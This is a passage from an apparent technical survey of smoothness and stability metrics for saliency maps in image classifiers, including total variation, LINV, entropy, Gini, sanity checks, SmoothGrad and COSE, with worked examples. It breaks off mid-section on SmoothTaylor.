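Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. In 1992 Leonid Rudin, Stanley Osher and Emad Fatemi used it to clean up noisy pictures, by finding a picture that stayed close to the original but had less total variation. This removes speckle and preserves edges better than blurring does. A row of pixels that rises from 0 to 1 has a total variation of 1 whether it rises in one jump or in a hundred small steps, so softening an edge does not lower the total. Speckle goes up and down repeatedly, and every change adds to the total. The machine-learning library TensorFlow has a function, *tf.image.total_variation*, that computes the sum of absolute differences, and its documentation describes the result as a measure of how much noise is in an image.

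Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, used total variation to help find a map. Their map is a mask $m$ with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 1 leaves the pixel alone and 0 deletes it, for instance by blurring. A computer searches for the mask that deletes as little as possible while lowering the output score as far as possible:

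$$\min_{m}\ \lambda_1\lVert 1-m\rVert_1+\lambda_2\sum_{u}\lVert\nabla m(u)\rVert_\beta^\beta+\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[S_c(\Phi(x_\tau,m))\big]$$

The first term is the amount deleted, and the last is the output score after deletion, averaged over small random shifts $\tau$ of the picture. The middle term is a version of total variation, in which $\nabla m(u)$ contains the differences in mask value between pixel $u$ and its neighbours. Fong and Vedaldi raise these differences to the power $\beta=3$, which penalises sharp edges more than gradual ones. A jump from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the sum, while the same rise in four equal steps adds only $4\times(1/4)^3=1/16$.

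Fong and Vedaldi wanted smooth masks because an unconstrained search tends to find masks that exploit quirks in the network. For a photograph of a cup, the search drew elaborate swirls along the rim, and the network no longer recognised the picture. For a photograph with a pole, it left the pole alone and put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky. A mask with a simple, regular shape is less able to exploit such quirks. The settings listed for both failures already include the smoothness penalty, which was one of several safeguards. The others were a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells, the random shifts, and blur in place of a constant colour. Smoothness here supported a test of the network's output by keeping the altered picture close to something the network might normally receive.

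Two years later, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) dropped the penalty in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*. They object that the output score, the mask's area and its smoothness have no common unit, and that different weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ produce different masks with no clear way to compare them. Their new method fixes the area in advance and searches only among masks that are smooth enough by construction. Other researchers kept the penalty, and *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (2025) uses the plain sum of absolute differences to suppress isolated spots in a mask.

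The lack of a common unit also makes it hard to rank attribution methods by output sensitivity and smoothness together, because neither measure determines how much extra smoothness would make up for a given loss of output sensitivity. Goh and colleagues report the two numbers side by side without adding them.

### Average total variation

Goh and colleagues turned total variation into a score for finished maps. They prepare a map and compute its average total variation (ATV) as follows:

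1. Take the absolute value of every pixel's importance.
2. Find the 99th percentile, and lower every value above it to that level.
3. Subtract the smallest value and divide by the range, so that the values run from 0 to 1.
4. Add up the absolute differences between all pairs of horizontal or vertical neighbours, and divide by the number of pixels.

For a prepared map $M$ with height $h$ and width $w$, the last step is

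$$\mathrm{ATV}(M)=\frac{1}{h\,w}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{N}}|M_i-M_j|$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of neighbouring pairs. Lower values mean a smoother map.

A map of 4 by 4 pixels has 24 pairs of adjacent pixels, 12 horizontal and 12 vertical. On a checkerboard of zeros and ones, every pair differs by 1, so the ATV is 24/16, or 1.5. If the left half of the map is 0 and the right half is 1, only the four pairs that cross the middle differ, and the ATV is 4/16, or 0.25. A blank map has an ATV of 0, the best possible value, so a low ATV alone is not enough to conclude that a map is good.

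Almost every pixel in a large map is paired with the pixel to its right and the one below it, so the ATV of a checkerboard approaches 2. Independent values drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 differ by 1/3 on average, which gives an ATV of about 0.67.

### Several scales

ATV compares only adjacent pixels, so its value depends on how fine the map's detail is. Blotches ten pixels wide get a much lower ATV than single-pixel speckle of the same contrast, though they may clutter the map just as badly. Goh and colleagues therefore repeat the measurement on a Gaussian pyramid, a series of smaller and smaller copies of the map. They blur the map slightly, shrink its sides by a factor of 1.5, compute the ATV again, and continue until the map is smaller than 30 by 30 pixels. For a map 224 pixels wide, the copies are about 149, 100, 66, 44 and 29 pixels wide.

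The published code of Goh and colleagues has the same settings as defaults. It requires the image-processing library scikit-image, whose function *skimage.transform.pyramids.pyramid_gaussian* keeps the original picture as the first level. For a shrinking factor of 1.5, the function's default blur has a standard deviation of half a pixel.

Goh and colleagues then average the ATV at each scale over all images, plot the averages against the scale, and compute the area under the curve with Simpson's rule, which fits parabolas through the points. This area is the AUTVC, and a lower value means smoother maps.

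The 4 by 4 maps show what the extra scales contribute. Averaging every block of 2 by 2 pixels halves the width and height of each map. Each block of the checkerboard contains two zeros and two ones, so the smaller map is ½ everywhere. The map with two halves keeps its edge, and two of its four remaining pairs of adjacent pixels differ by 1.

| Map | ATV at 4 by 4 | ATV at 2 by 2 | Average of the two |
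|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Two halves | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The smaller maps are not stretched back to the range from 0 to 1. The checkerboard and the two halves swap ranks at the coarser scale, but the two halves still have the better average.

The rise for the two halves follows a general rule. A straight edge from top to bottom of an $h$ by $h$ map creates $h$ pairs that differ by 1, among $h^2$ pixels, so its ATV is

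$$\frac{h}{h^2}=\frac{1}{h}$$

Each shrinking step divides $h$ by 1.5 and multiplies the edge's ATV by 1.5. The ATV of any simple shape's outline grows in the same way, because the outline's length in pixels shrinks in proportion to $h$ while the number of pixels shrinks in proportion to $h^2$.

By contrast, the ATV of random speckle falls by a factor of about 1.5 at each step. Shrinking by 1.5 merges about 2.25 pixels into one, and averaging that many independent values divides their spread by $\sqrt{2.25}=1.5$. At 224 pixels, random noise has an ATV of 0.67, about 150 times the 0.0045 of a straight edge. After five steps the values are roughly 0.09 and 0.034, so the noise is less than three times as high. Coarse scales thus give structure far more weight relative to pixel noise than fine scales do.

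Fine speckle still accounts for most of the total. If each step counts as one unit along the horizontal axis, the noise in this calculation has an AUTVC of about 1.4, and roughly two thirds of that area comes from the first two steps. The straight edge has an AUTVC of about 0.07. Goh and colleagues report values between 0.85 and 1.79 for real maps, much closer to the noise than to the straight edge.

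### What clipping, scaling and dropping signs do

Scaling each map to the range from 0 to 1 makes ATV independent of the map's units. Multiplying a map by ten leaves its ATV unchanged, so a gradient map can be compared with an Integrated Gradients map despite their different units. But scaling also removes real differences in contrast. If a map's values all lie between 0.500 and 0.501, scaling stretches that range a thousandfold, and the faint variation counts as much as speckle between 0 and 1.

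Clipping stops a few extreme pixels from distorting the score. If one pixel were 100 times larger than any other, scaling without clipping would squeeze the rest of the map into the bottom hundredth of the range. The ATV of its speckle would drop from 0.67 to about 0.007, and the noisy map would score as smooth. A 224 by 224 map has 50,176 pixels, so clipping at the 99th percentile caps the largest 502.

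If 2% of the pixels are extreme, clipping at the 99th percentile barely helps, because that percentile is itself an extreme value. If those pixels are isolated and the rest are close to zero, each extreme pixel differs from its four neighbours by about 1, which gives an ATV of $4\times0.02=0.08$. This is 1/25 of the ATV of a checkerboard, although a person would see a map full of dots.

Taking absolute values can hide noise completely. If a map alternates between +1 and −1 from pixel to pixel, every absolute value is 1, so the prepared map is flat and has an ATV of 0. ATV therefore cannot distinguish a patch where evidence for and against a class alternates from a patch of uniform support. There are still reasons to drop signs. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a dark ball on a bright background gives a negative gradient and a bright ball on a dark background gives a positive one, although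 the ball matters equally in both pictures. They got clearer maps from absolute values for everyday photographs, but the sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black.

### Total variation with signs

Herdt and colleagues needed a measure that keeps signs, because the pattern they wanted to remove can consist of sign changes. The pattern comes from convolutions with a stride of 2, which slide a small grid of weights across the input two pixels at a time, so each pixel is multiplied by only some of the weights. In their example, the input is 16 by 16 pixels and the grid contains three weights of 1 and one of −1. The gradient of the summed output is −1 at one pixel in every 2 by 2 block and 1 at the other three. Taking absolute values would make the gradient map 1 everywhere and hide the pattern.

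They prepare a map $z$ by subtracting its mean $\mu(z)$ and dividing by the mean absolute value of what remains:

$$z'=z-\mu(z),\qquad \mathrm{TV}\!\left(\frac{z'}{\mu(|z'|)}\right)$$

A hidden layer has many channels, so they do this for each channel separately and average the results. In the stride example, the mean is 0.5 and the mean absolute value after subtraction is 0.75. After dividing by 0.75, the pixels at −1 differ from their neighbours by 2/0.75, or about 2.7, so the pattern has a high total variation.

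This measure is also independent of a map's units, but it treats isolated spikes very differently. Dividing by the range, as Goh and colleagues do, gives the map with 2% of its pixels lit a value of 0.08 per pixel, against 2 for a checkerboard, which makes the spiky map 25 times smoother. Dividing by the mean absolute value gives 2.04 and 4, which makes it only about twice as smooth. Two papers that both report "total variation" can therefore rank the same maps differently.

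Herdt and colleagues tried three ways to remove the checkerboard pattern. The first was to train replacement layers that shrink the image without skipping pixels. The second was to average four slightly shifted copies of the gradient, which doesn't change the network's outputs. The third was to average the layer's output over four shifted inputs, which does change them. The table shows their results for DeepLift, an attribution method that, like Integrated Gradients, compares an image with a baseline. Changes are relative to maps from the original network.

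| Change to the network or its gradient | Total variation | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement layers | −10.5% | +2.1% | +11.8% |
| Averaged gradients | −13.9% | +0.8% | +16.2% |
| Averaged outputs | −17.2% | −7.0% | +44.2% |

All three changes made the maps smoother and the deletion scores worse, and the scores worsened most where the maps became smoothest. The last row is weak evidence because averaging the outputs also cut the accuracy of one network, ResNet34, from 73% to 53%, so its maps explain a less accurate model. The other rows are stronger evidence. Herdt and colleagues suggest that a network with stride-2 convolutions may rely on some pixels more than on their neighbours. If so, part of the checkerboard accurately showed what the network did, and removing it made the pathology maps easier to read but less faithful to the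 network.

### Estimates of noise variance

Total variation counts edges as well as noise. Myana and colleagues wanted a measure of the noise alone, and adapted two methods that image researchers use to estimate the noise level of a picture. The simpler one, LINV-C, passes a 3 by 3 filter over the map $A$:

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}1&-2&1\\-2&4&-2\\1&-2&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{36(H-2)(W-2)}\sum_{i,j}(A*S)_{ij}^2$$

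Here $A*S$ is the filter's output at each pixel that has neighbours on all sides, and $H$ and $W$ are the map's height and width. The filter gives zero wherever the map is flat, slopes evenly, or has a straight horizontal or vertical edge, but it lets independent noise through. The squares of the filter's nine numbers add up to 36, so noise of variance $\sigma^2$ produces an average squared output of $36\sigma^2$, and dividing by 36 recovers the variance.

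On the 4 by 4 map with two halves, the filter's output is 0 everywhere, so the estimated noise is also 0, even though the edge between the halves adds 0.25 to the ATV. On the checkerboard, the output is 8 or −8 at each of the four inner pixels, and the estimate is 64/36, or about 1.78.

LINV-P cuts the map into small patches and measures how their pixels vary together. Coherent structure concentrates the variation in a few patterns, while noise spreads it evenly over all of them. LINV-P computes the variance of each pattern (an eigenvalue of the patches' covariance matrix), discards the largest variances until the mean of the rest equals their median, and takes that mean as the noise variance.

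Both scores report the variance on a reversed logarithmic scale, so that higher means cleaner:

$$\mathrm{LINV}=-\log_{10}(\sigma^2)$$

Neither score includes a scaling step. Dividing every value in a map by 10 divides the variance by 100, and

$$-\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{100}\right)=-\log_{10}(\sigma^2)+2$$

The map gains 2 points although it looks the same when plotted. Myana and colleagues acknowledge that LINV is not normalised for scale. One attribution method can therefore score higher than another on LINV because its maps are cleaner, its values are smaller, or both. Rescaling a map would not affect its ATV.

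### Entropy, sparsity and compressibility

Some researchers measure how concentrated a map is instead of how smooth it is. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020), by Umang Bhatt, Adrian Weller and José Moura, argues that an explanation that uses every input may be too difficult to understand even if it is faithful. It defines complexity as the entropy of each pixel's share of the total importance:

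$$P_i=\frac{|M_i|}{\sum_j|M_j|},\qquad H=-\sum_i P_i\ln P_i$$

Entropy is zero when one pixel has all the importance, and highest when all pixels have equal shares. Myana and colleagues divide it by its maximum, so it runs from 0 to 1. They also compute a histogram entropy, which sorts the pixels into 256 grey levels and measures how evenly the pixels are spread across those levels, on a scale from 0 to 8 bits.

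Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, prefer the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. They want sparse maps because a short explanation can then list only the inputs that matter, for example when a bank has to explain a decision on a loan. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) still uses this index and gives the formula as

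$$G=1-2\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{|M|_{(k)}}{\sum_j|M_j|}\cdot\frac{N-k+0.5}{N}$$

where $|M|_{(1)}$ to $|M|_{(N)}$ are the absolute values in rising order. The index is 0 when all pixels have the same importance and approaches 1 when a single pixel has all of it.

Neither entropy nor the Gini index depends on where the pixels are. Entropy is a sum over pixels, and a sum is the same in any order. The Gini formula sorts the values before doing anything else, which discards their positions. Scrambling a map's pixels therefore leaves both measures exactly as they were, even if the result is pure speckle. The 4 by 4 checkerboard is a rearrangement of the map with two halves, since each contains eight zeros and eight ones:

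| Measure | All pixels equal | Two halves | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATV | 0 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Noise variance from LINV-C | 0 | 0 | 1.78 |
| Entropy as a share of its maximum | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Histogram entropy | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Gini index | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first column also shows that a map with equal importance everywhere has the best possible ATV and the worst possible Gini index, so the two metrics correspond to opposite meanings of "simple".

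The size of a compressed image file depends on where the values in a map are positioned. Myana and colleagues save each map as a JPEG at quality 90 and divide the file's size by that of the uncompressed map. JPEG describes small blocks of a picture as sums of waves and stores the finest waves only roughly, so a smooth map takes up less space than a speckled one. They also measure how much the saved picture differs from the original. Fine detail of any origin affects both numbers. Myana and colleagues point out that a map that traces an object's outline sharply may compress less well than a blurred map even if it is no noisier.

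*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) splits the gradient map into spatial frequencies, from broad patches to pixel-by-pixel alternation, and measures the power $S(\omega)$ at each frequency $\omega$. The score is the average frequency weighted by power. A checkerboard scores high, and a map split into two uniform halves scores low. Multiplying the map by a constant doesn't change the score. The paper uses the average because it is simple and worked well in practice. Other summaries of high-frequency content would also work, according to the paper.

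## The case against rewarding smoothness

A program can compute a map's total variation, noise estimates, entropies and Gini index without access to the network or the picture. A map of what the network did therefore gets the same scores as any other image with the same texture. A blank map has the best possible ATV, although it contains no information.

### Better scores without the network

Blurring is an easy way to improve a smoothness score. A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, so the blurred map is a weighted average of slightly shifted copies $M_s$ of the original. The weights $w_s$ add up to 1. Ignoring the borders, every copy has the same total variation as the original, and averaging maps cannot produce more variation than they have on average:

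$$\mathrm{TV}\Big(\sum_s w_s M_s\Big)\le\sum_s w_s\,\mathrm{TV}(M_s)=\mathrm{TV}(M)$$

Blurring a saliency map never raises its total variation, regardless of what the network did. ATV is slightly harder to improve because its scaling step restores some of the lost contrast. If the map is uniform random noise, replacing each pixel with the average of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood still cuts the ATV from 0.67 to about 0.2. But blurring can raise the ATV of a map of isolated dots. If the dots cover 2% of the pixels, the same blur turns each dot into a 3 by 3 square, scaling restores the square to full brightness, and the ATV rises from 0.08 to 0.24.

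Goh and colleagues do not judge maps by smoothness alone. They report AUPC as well, and on that measure a blank map would do no better than a random ranking. But someone could still exploit the pair of scores. Take the map with the best AUPC and find its 30 top-ranked windows. Give the first window a flat value of 1.00, the second 0.99, and so on, and set everything else to zero. The new map ranks the same windows in the same order, so its AUPC is identical. Only the outlines of the windows now add to its total variation. Each outline has 60 pairs of neighbouring pixels, so the ATV of a 224 by 224 map is at most

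$$\frac{30\times 60}{224^2}\approx 0.036$$

An outline's contribution grows by a factor of 1.5 at each coarser scale, so the map of flat squares has an AUTVC of at most about 0.6. The best real map that Goh and colleagues tested scored 0.85. The map of flat squares may even be easier to read than the original, but its better score doesn't come from any new information about the network.

### Clean maps that barely depend on the network

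A map can also look clean because it mostly reproduces the picture. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down until all were random, and compared the new map with the original at each stage. In the second, they trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. This network can only guess on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained network.

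Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, did the same. Both methods produced maps much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

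Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance with a tiny network that applies one 3 by 3 filter, then ReLU, and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby units are on. Across a uniform patch, the same units are on, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern changes and the gradient changes with it, so the edge appears in the map even if the filter is random.

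These results show that a map's clean appearance is poor evidence that it depends on the network. They do not count against smoothness itself, because both smooth Grad-CAM maps and speckled raw gradient maps passed.

For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on whether the signs were kept. With absolute values, the maps stayed similar to the original, and the outline of a bird was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers. The rank correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline multiplies an average gradient by the pixel values, so the image remains visible in the map even when the gradient is meaningless. ATV also discards signs, so for Integrated Gradients it measures the part of the map that depends least on what the network learned.

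### Doubts about the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the outcome depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a map from a random network may mark the digit too, and the similarity is not evidence about the attribution method. They built tasks in which the correct map would differ from a random network's map. In one, they put two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient marked only the relevant photograph for the trained network but marked both photographs for a random one, so Guided Backpropagation passed. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful map must depend on the network, but suspect that this requirement is too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

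Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a bias in the opposite direction to that of total variation. A common way to compare the maps before and after randomisation is the structural similarity index (SSIM), where 1 means identical:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A,B)=\frac{k_1+2\,\bar A\,\bar B}{k_1+\bar A^2+\bar B^2}\cdot\frac{k_2+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{k_2+\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)}$$

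Here $\bar A$ and $\bar B$ are the means of the two maps within a patch, Var and Cov are their variances and covariance over the same patch, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are small constants. If both maps are independent random noise, the covariance is zero on average and the similarity is close to its minimum. A method that ignores the network and outputs fresh noise each time would therefore get an excellent score. Noisy gradient methods benefit from the same effect, so this test favours speckled maps, just as total variation favours blank ones.

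A faithful map should also stay partly the same when only the top layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no choice of weights above them can make the output depend on it. Skip connections also preserve some of the original computation by carrying signal past randomised layers. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the output scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals because most of the signal bypassed that layer.

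They also ran an output test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing the 30 most important regions of each with blurred copies. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients, which reversed the ranking from the randomisation test. Several versions of LRP also beat them. Some of the researchers had helped invent LRP, which does poorly under randomisation, so they had an interest in the outcome. But their argument about noise follows from the formula. They conclude that randomisation should be used only as a pass-or-fail test.

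Other researchers have tried to fix the test. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes one version that uses sampling to reduce the influence of noise, and another that doesn't use similarity measures.

### When the speckle belongs to the gradient

Removing speckle may remove accurate information, because the gradients of a deep ReLU network can change abruptly between nearby inputs. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2025) studied the trade-offs of raising SmoothGrad's noise level $\sigma$.

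The gain is stability against accidents of training. Let $M_S(x)$ be the map for picture $x$ from a network trained on a set of pictures $S$, and let $\bar M(x)$ be the average map over all training sets of that size. Ye and Farnia define the stability error as

$$\epsilon_{\text{stability}}=\sup_{S,S',x}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert M_S(x)-\bar M(x)\rVert-\lVert M_{S'}(x)-\bar M(x)\rVert\Big]$$

where $S$ and $S'$ differ in a single example and the expectation is over the randomness of training. It is the most that swapping one training example can change a map's expected distance from the average map.

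The loss is what they call fidelity error, the expected distance between the smoothed and the unsmoothed map in the worst case:

$$\epsilon_{\text{fidelity}}=\sup_{S,x}\ \mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[M_S(x+z)\big]-M_S(x)\Big\rVert$$

They prove that for SmoothGrad this error is at most $\Lambda\sigma\sqrt m$, which grows in proportion to the noise level $\sigma$. Here $m$ is the number of input values and $\Lambda$ depends on the size of the network's weights. The noise moves the picture by at most $\sigma\sqrt m$ on average, so if the gradient changes by at most $\Lambda$ per unit of distance, the averaged gradient can differ from the original by at most the product of the two.

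This reasoning requires a continuous gradient, but a ReLU network's gradient jumps where a unit switches on. At those points, the averaged gradient differs from the raw one by a fixed amount, however little noise SmoothGrad adds.

The bound on the stability error gets tighter as the noise increases. It equals the bound for the raw gradient multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{K}{\sigma}\right)^{1/(\beta c+1)}$$

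where $K$ depends on the weights, $\beta$ on how sharply the training loss curves, and $c$ on the size of the training steps. Ye and Farnia's introduction describes this as an improvement by a factor of $1/\sigma$, but the theorem gives that rate only when $\beta c$ is close to zero. If $\beta c=1$, doubling the noise divides the bound by about 1.4. A lower bound of this kind is a lower ceiling on the error, which is not proof that the error itself falls.

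As $\sigma$ grows without limit, the bound and the SmoothGrad map both go to zero. The map becomes perfectly stable, but only because it is blank. The theorem assumes normalised inputs, which keep the network's output score within fixed limits. Averaging such a score over ever wider noise flattens it, so its gradient goes to zero.

Ye and Farnia split the training pictures of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet into two halves and trained a network on each half. Smoothing with more noise consistently brought the two networks' maps closer together and moved them further from the unsmoothed maps. These distances weren't adjusted for the size of the maps' values, so some of the added stability could come from smaller values. A further comparison on ImageNet is less open to this objection because it also measures the overlap between the 500 most important pixels in each map, which is the number of pixels in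 both sets divided by the number in either. Each smoothed map in this comparison averages the maps for 100 noisy copies of a picture, with noise at 15% of the pixel range.

| Difference between the two networks | Method | SSIM, raw | SSIM, smoothed | Overlap, raw | Overlap, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | Gradient | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Training pictures | Integrated Gradients | 0.270 | 0.326 | 0.085 | 0.163 |
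| Training pictures | Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.110 | 0.158 |
| Training recipe | Gradient | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| Architecture (Swin-T, ConvNeXt-T) | Gradient | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.100 |
| Architecture (Swin-T, ConvNeXt-T) | Integrated Gradients | 0.268 | 0.242 | 0.053 | 0.121 |

Smoothing roughly doubled the overlap for gradient maps, but only to 0.122, which means the two networks share about 110 of their top 500 pixels. Smoothness can also make maps look more stable than they are, as the Grad-CAM row shows. The Grad-CAM maps are very similar by SSIM because they consist of large, soft blobs, yet their most important pixels barely overlap.

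### What "fidelity" leaves out

Ye and Farnia use "fidelity" to mean closeness to the unsmoothed map. Unlike output sensitivity, it can be measured without altering a picture. By this definition, the raw gradient has perfect fidelity for every network, including the one where Samek and colleagues found that the gradient ranked regions worse than chance.

In the one-input network from earlier, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, the output has levelled off at $x=2$ and the raw gradient is zero. SmoothGrad with $\sigma=1$ samples points below 1, where the slope is 1, about 16% of the time, so the smoothed gradient is about 0.16. The smoothed map therefore has a fidelity error of about 0.16, but unlike the raw gradient, it gives some importance to the network's only input.

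The gradient at a single point can be an exact slope and still explain the prediction poorly. Binder and colleagues go further and describe the gradient of a deep network as "largely decoupled from the actual prediction". If they are right, a saliency map loses little by differing from the raw gradient. But a smoothed map is not necessarily better because it differs, since a blank map is also far from the raw gradient.

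Some speckle, such as the checkerboard that Herdt and colleagues removed, comes from the architecture. If such a pattern appears whatever the picture contains, filtering it out may help a reader see which parts of the picture mattered, even if it worsens deletion scores somewhat.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what the map is for. Ye and Farnia suggest that someone debugging a misclassification needs high fidelity, because they are looking for the quirks of that particular network. A medical researcher who uses a network to learn which features of a retinal scan are related to anaemia needs stability, because a pattern that disappears after retraining is probably unrelated to anaemia.

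### Do people prefer smoother maps?

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* offers some evidence that people find smoother maps more helpful. The experiment compared gradient maps from a network with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and one with adversarial training plus a layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps. Sixty-five graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision each rated 60 maps, without knowing which network each came from. They rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the map gave enough information to understand the decision, and that it made them trust the classification. At the end, they saw the three maps for the same picture side by side and chose the most comprehensible.

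| Network | Enough information | Trust | Chosen as most comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial training | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial training with blurring | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

Most of the rise in the ratings came from adversarial training. Blurring added 0.34 to the information rating but only 0.06 to trust. The blurring was also applied inside the network, so the three maps explain three different networks. The result therefore does not show that smoothing a finished map would help.

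The participants gave opinions and did not have to use the maps for a task, such as predicting an output or finding a fault. They also placed more trust in the less accurate network. On ordinary pictures from CIFAR-10, one of the two collections in the study, the network with blurring, which they trusted more, was right 80.8% of the time, compared with 90.9% for the network with ordinary training. The network with blurring was better at resisting adversarial examples, but participants could not judge that from the maps.

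### Stability scores reward constant maps too

If smoothing is worthwhile because it buys stability, one could measure stability directly. Max-sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed alongside infidelity, is the largest change in a map when the picture changes by at most $r$:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x)=\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le r}\ \lVert M(x')-M(x)\rVert$$

In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) scale each map to the same overall size, then estimate the maximum from 50 altered pictures with $r=0.1$. They point out that this is the only measure they study that isn't meant to test whether a map is correct.

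The local Lipschitz measure divides the change in the map by the change in the picture, so a large alteration may produce a larger change in the map:

$$L(x)=\max_{x'}\ \frac{\lVert M(x')-M(x)\rVert}{\lVert x'-x\rVert}$$

Relative input stability uses proportional changes instead, and considers only nearby pictures that the network puts in the same class:

$$\mathrm{RIS}(x)=\max_{x'}\ \frac{\left\lVert \dfrac{M(x')-M(x)}{M(x)}\right\rVert}{\max\left(\left\lVert \dfrac{x'-x}{x}\right\rVert,\ \epsilon\right)}$$

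The divisions inside the norms are pixel by pixel, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Lower is better on all three measures. An attribution method that gives every pixel of every picture an importance of 1 has $M(x')-M(x)=0$, so it scores 0 on each. Measuring stability directly therefore does not solve the blank-map problem.

Different kinds of stability can also conflict. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* measures relative output stability, which compares the change in the map with the change in the network's output. Adversarial training made the maps more stable when the image changed slightly, but worsened their relative output stability. Blurring the feature maps partly reversed this decline, but ordinary training still scored better on all three image datasets, for both gradient maps and Integrated Gradients.

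Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, try to prevent constant maps from winning by also requiring maps to change when the prediction changes. Their consistency score is the average SSIM between the maps of a picture and an altered copy, such as a flipped or brightened one, when the network gives both the same label. They flip the second map back before comparing. Their other score, which they call sensitivity, is the average of $1-\mathrm{SSIM}$ when the label differs, either because of the alteration or because the second map comes from an earlier stage of training. This is yet another meaning of the word and has nothing to do with output sensitivity. COSE is the harmonic mean of the two:

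$$\mathrm{COSE}=\frac{2\cdot\text{consistency}\cdot\text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency}+\text{sensitivity}}$$

A constant map has a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so its COSE is 0, whereas an ordinary average of the two would be 0.5.

COSE can still reward an uninformative method. Suppose a method's maps have an average similarity of $s$ whether or not the prediction changed. Its consistency is $s$ and its sensitivity is $1-s$, so its COSE is $2s(1-s)$, which peaks at 50% when $s$ is ½. A program that tossed a coin to choose between two fixed, very different maps would score close to 50%. Real methods should therefore score well above that.

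Across five image collections and four network architectures, average scores ranged from 54.6% for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, to 64.7% for Grad-CAM. Integrated Gradients scored 61.3% and SmoothGrad 57.9%. Grad-CAM had the highest consistency, but Daroya and colleagues note that it marks such large areas that it is hard to see what changed when the network changes. The problem was clearest on CUB200, which contains photographs of bird species that differ in small details. With a ResNet50 network, Grad-CAM scored 44% there, while Integrated Gradients, whose maps pick out finer detail, scored 60%.

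## Whether smoother maps do better on output tests

Goh and colleagues scored each map for both smoothness and output sensitivity, and Myana and colleagues did so in 2026 with other measures. In both studies, some smoother maps did worse on output tests. The conclusions we can draw about smoothing depend on what else differed between the maps and how each team chose its settings.

### SmoothTaylor

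Goh and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients with their own method, SmoothTaylor. It starts from Taylor's theorem, which estimates the output score of a picture $x$ from the score and gradient at a nearby picture $z$:

$$S_c(x)\approx S_c(z)+\sum_i (x_i-z_i)\,\frac{\partial S_c(z)}{\partial z_i}$$

Each term in the sum is one pixel's share of the difference between the two scores. SmoothTaylor makes $R$ copies of the picture, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, and averages the terms:

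$$\mathrm{ST}_i(x)=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\big(x_i-z_i^{(r)}\big)\frac{\partial S_c(z^{(r)})}{\partial z_i},\qquad z^{(r)}=x+\varepsilon^{(r)}$$

The method multiplies a gradient by a difference in pixel values, as Integrated Gradients does, but it needs no baseline. It also averages over noisy copies, and Goh and colleagues show that it is a special case of SmoothGrad.

The difference $x_i-z_i$ is the added noise with its sign reversed. If the output score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the gradient would be the same for every copy, the positive and negative noise would cancel, and the map would shrink towards zero as $R$ grew. In general, Gaussian noise gives the limit

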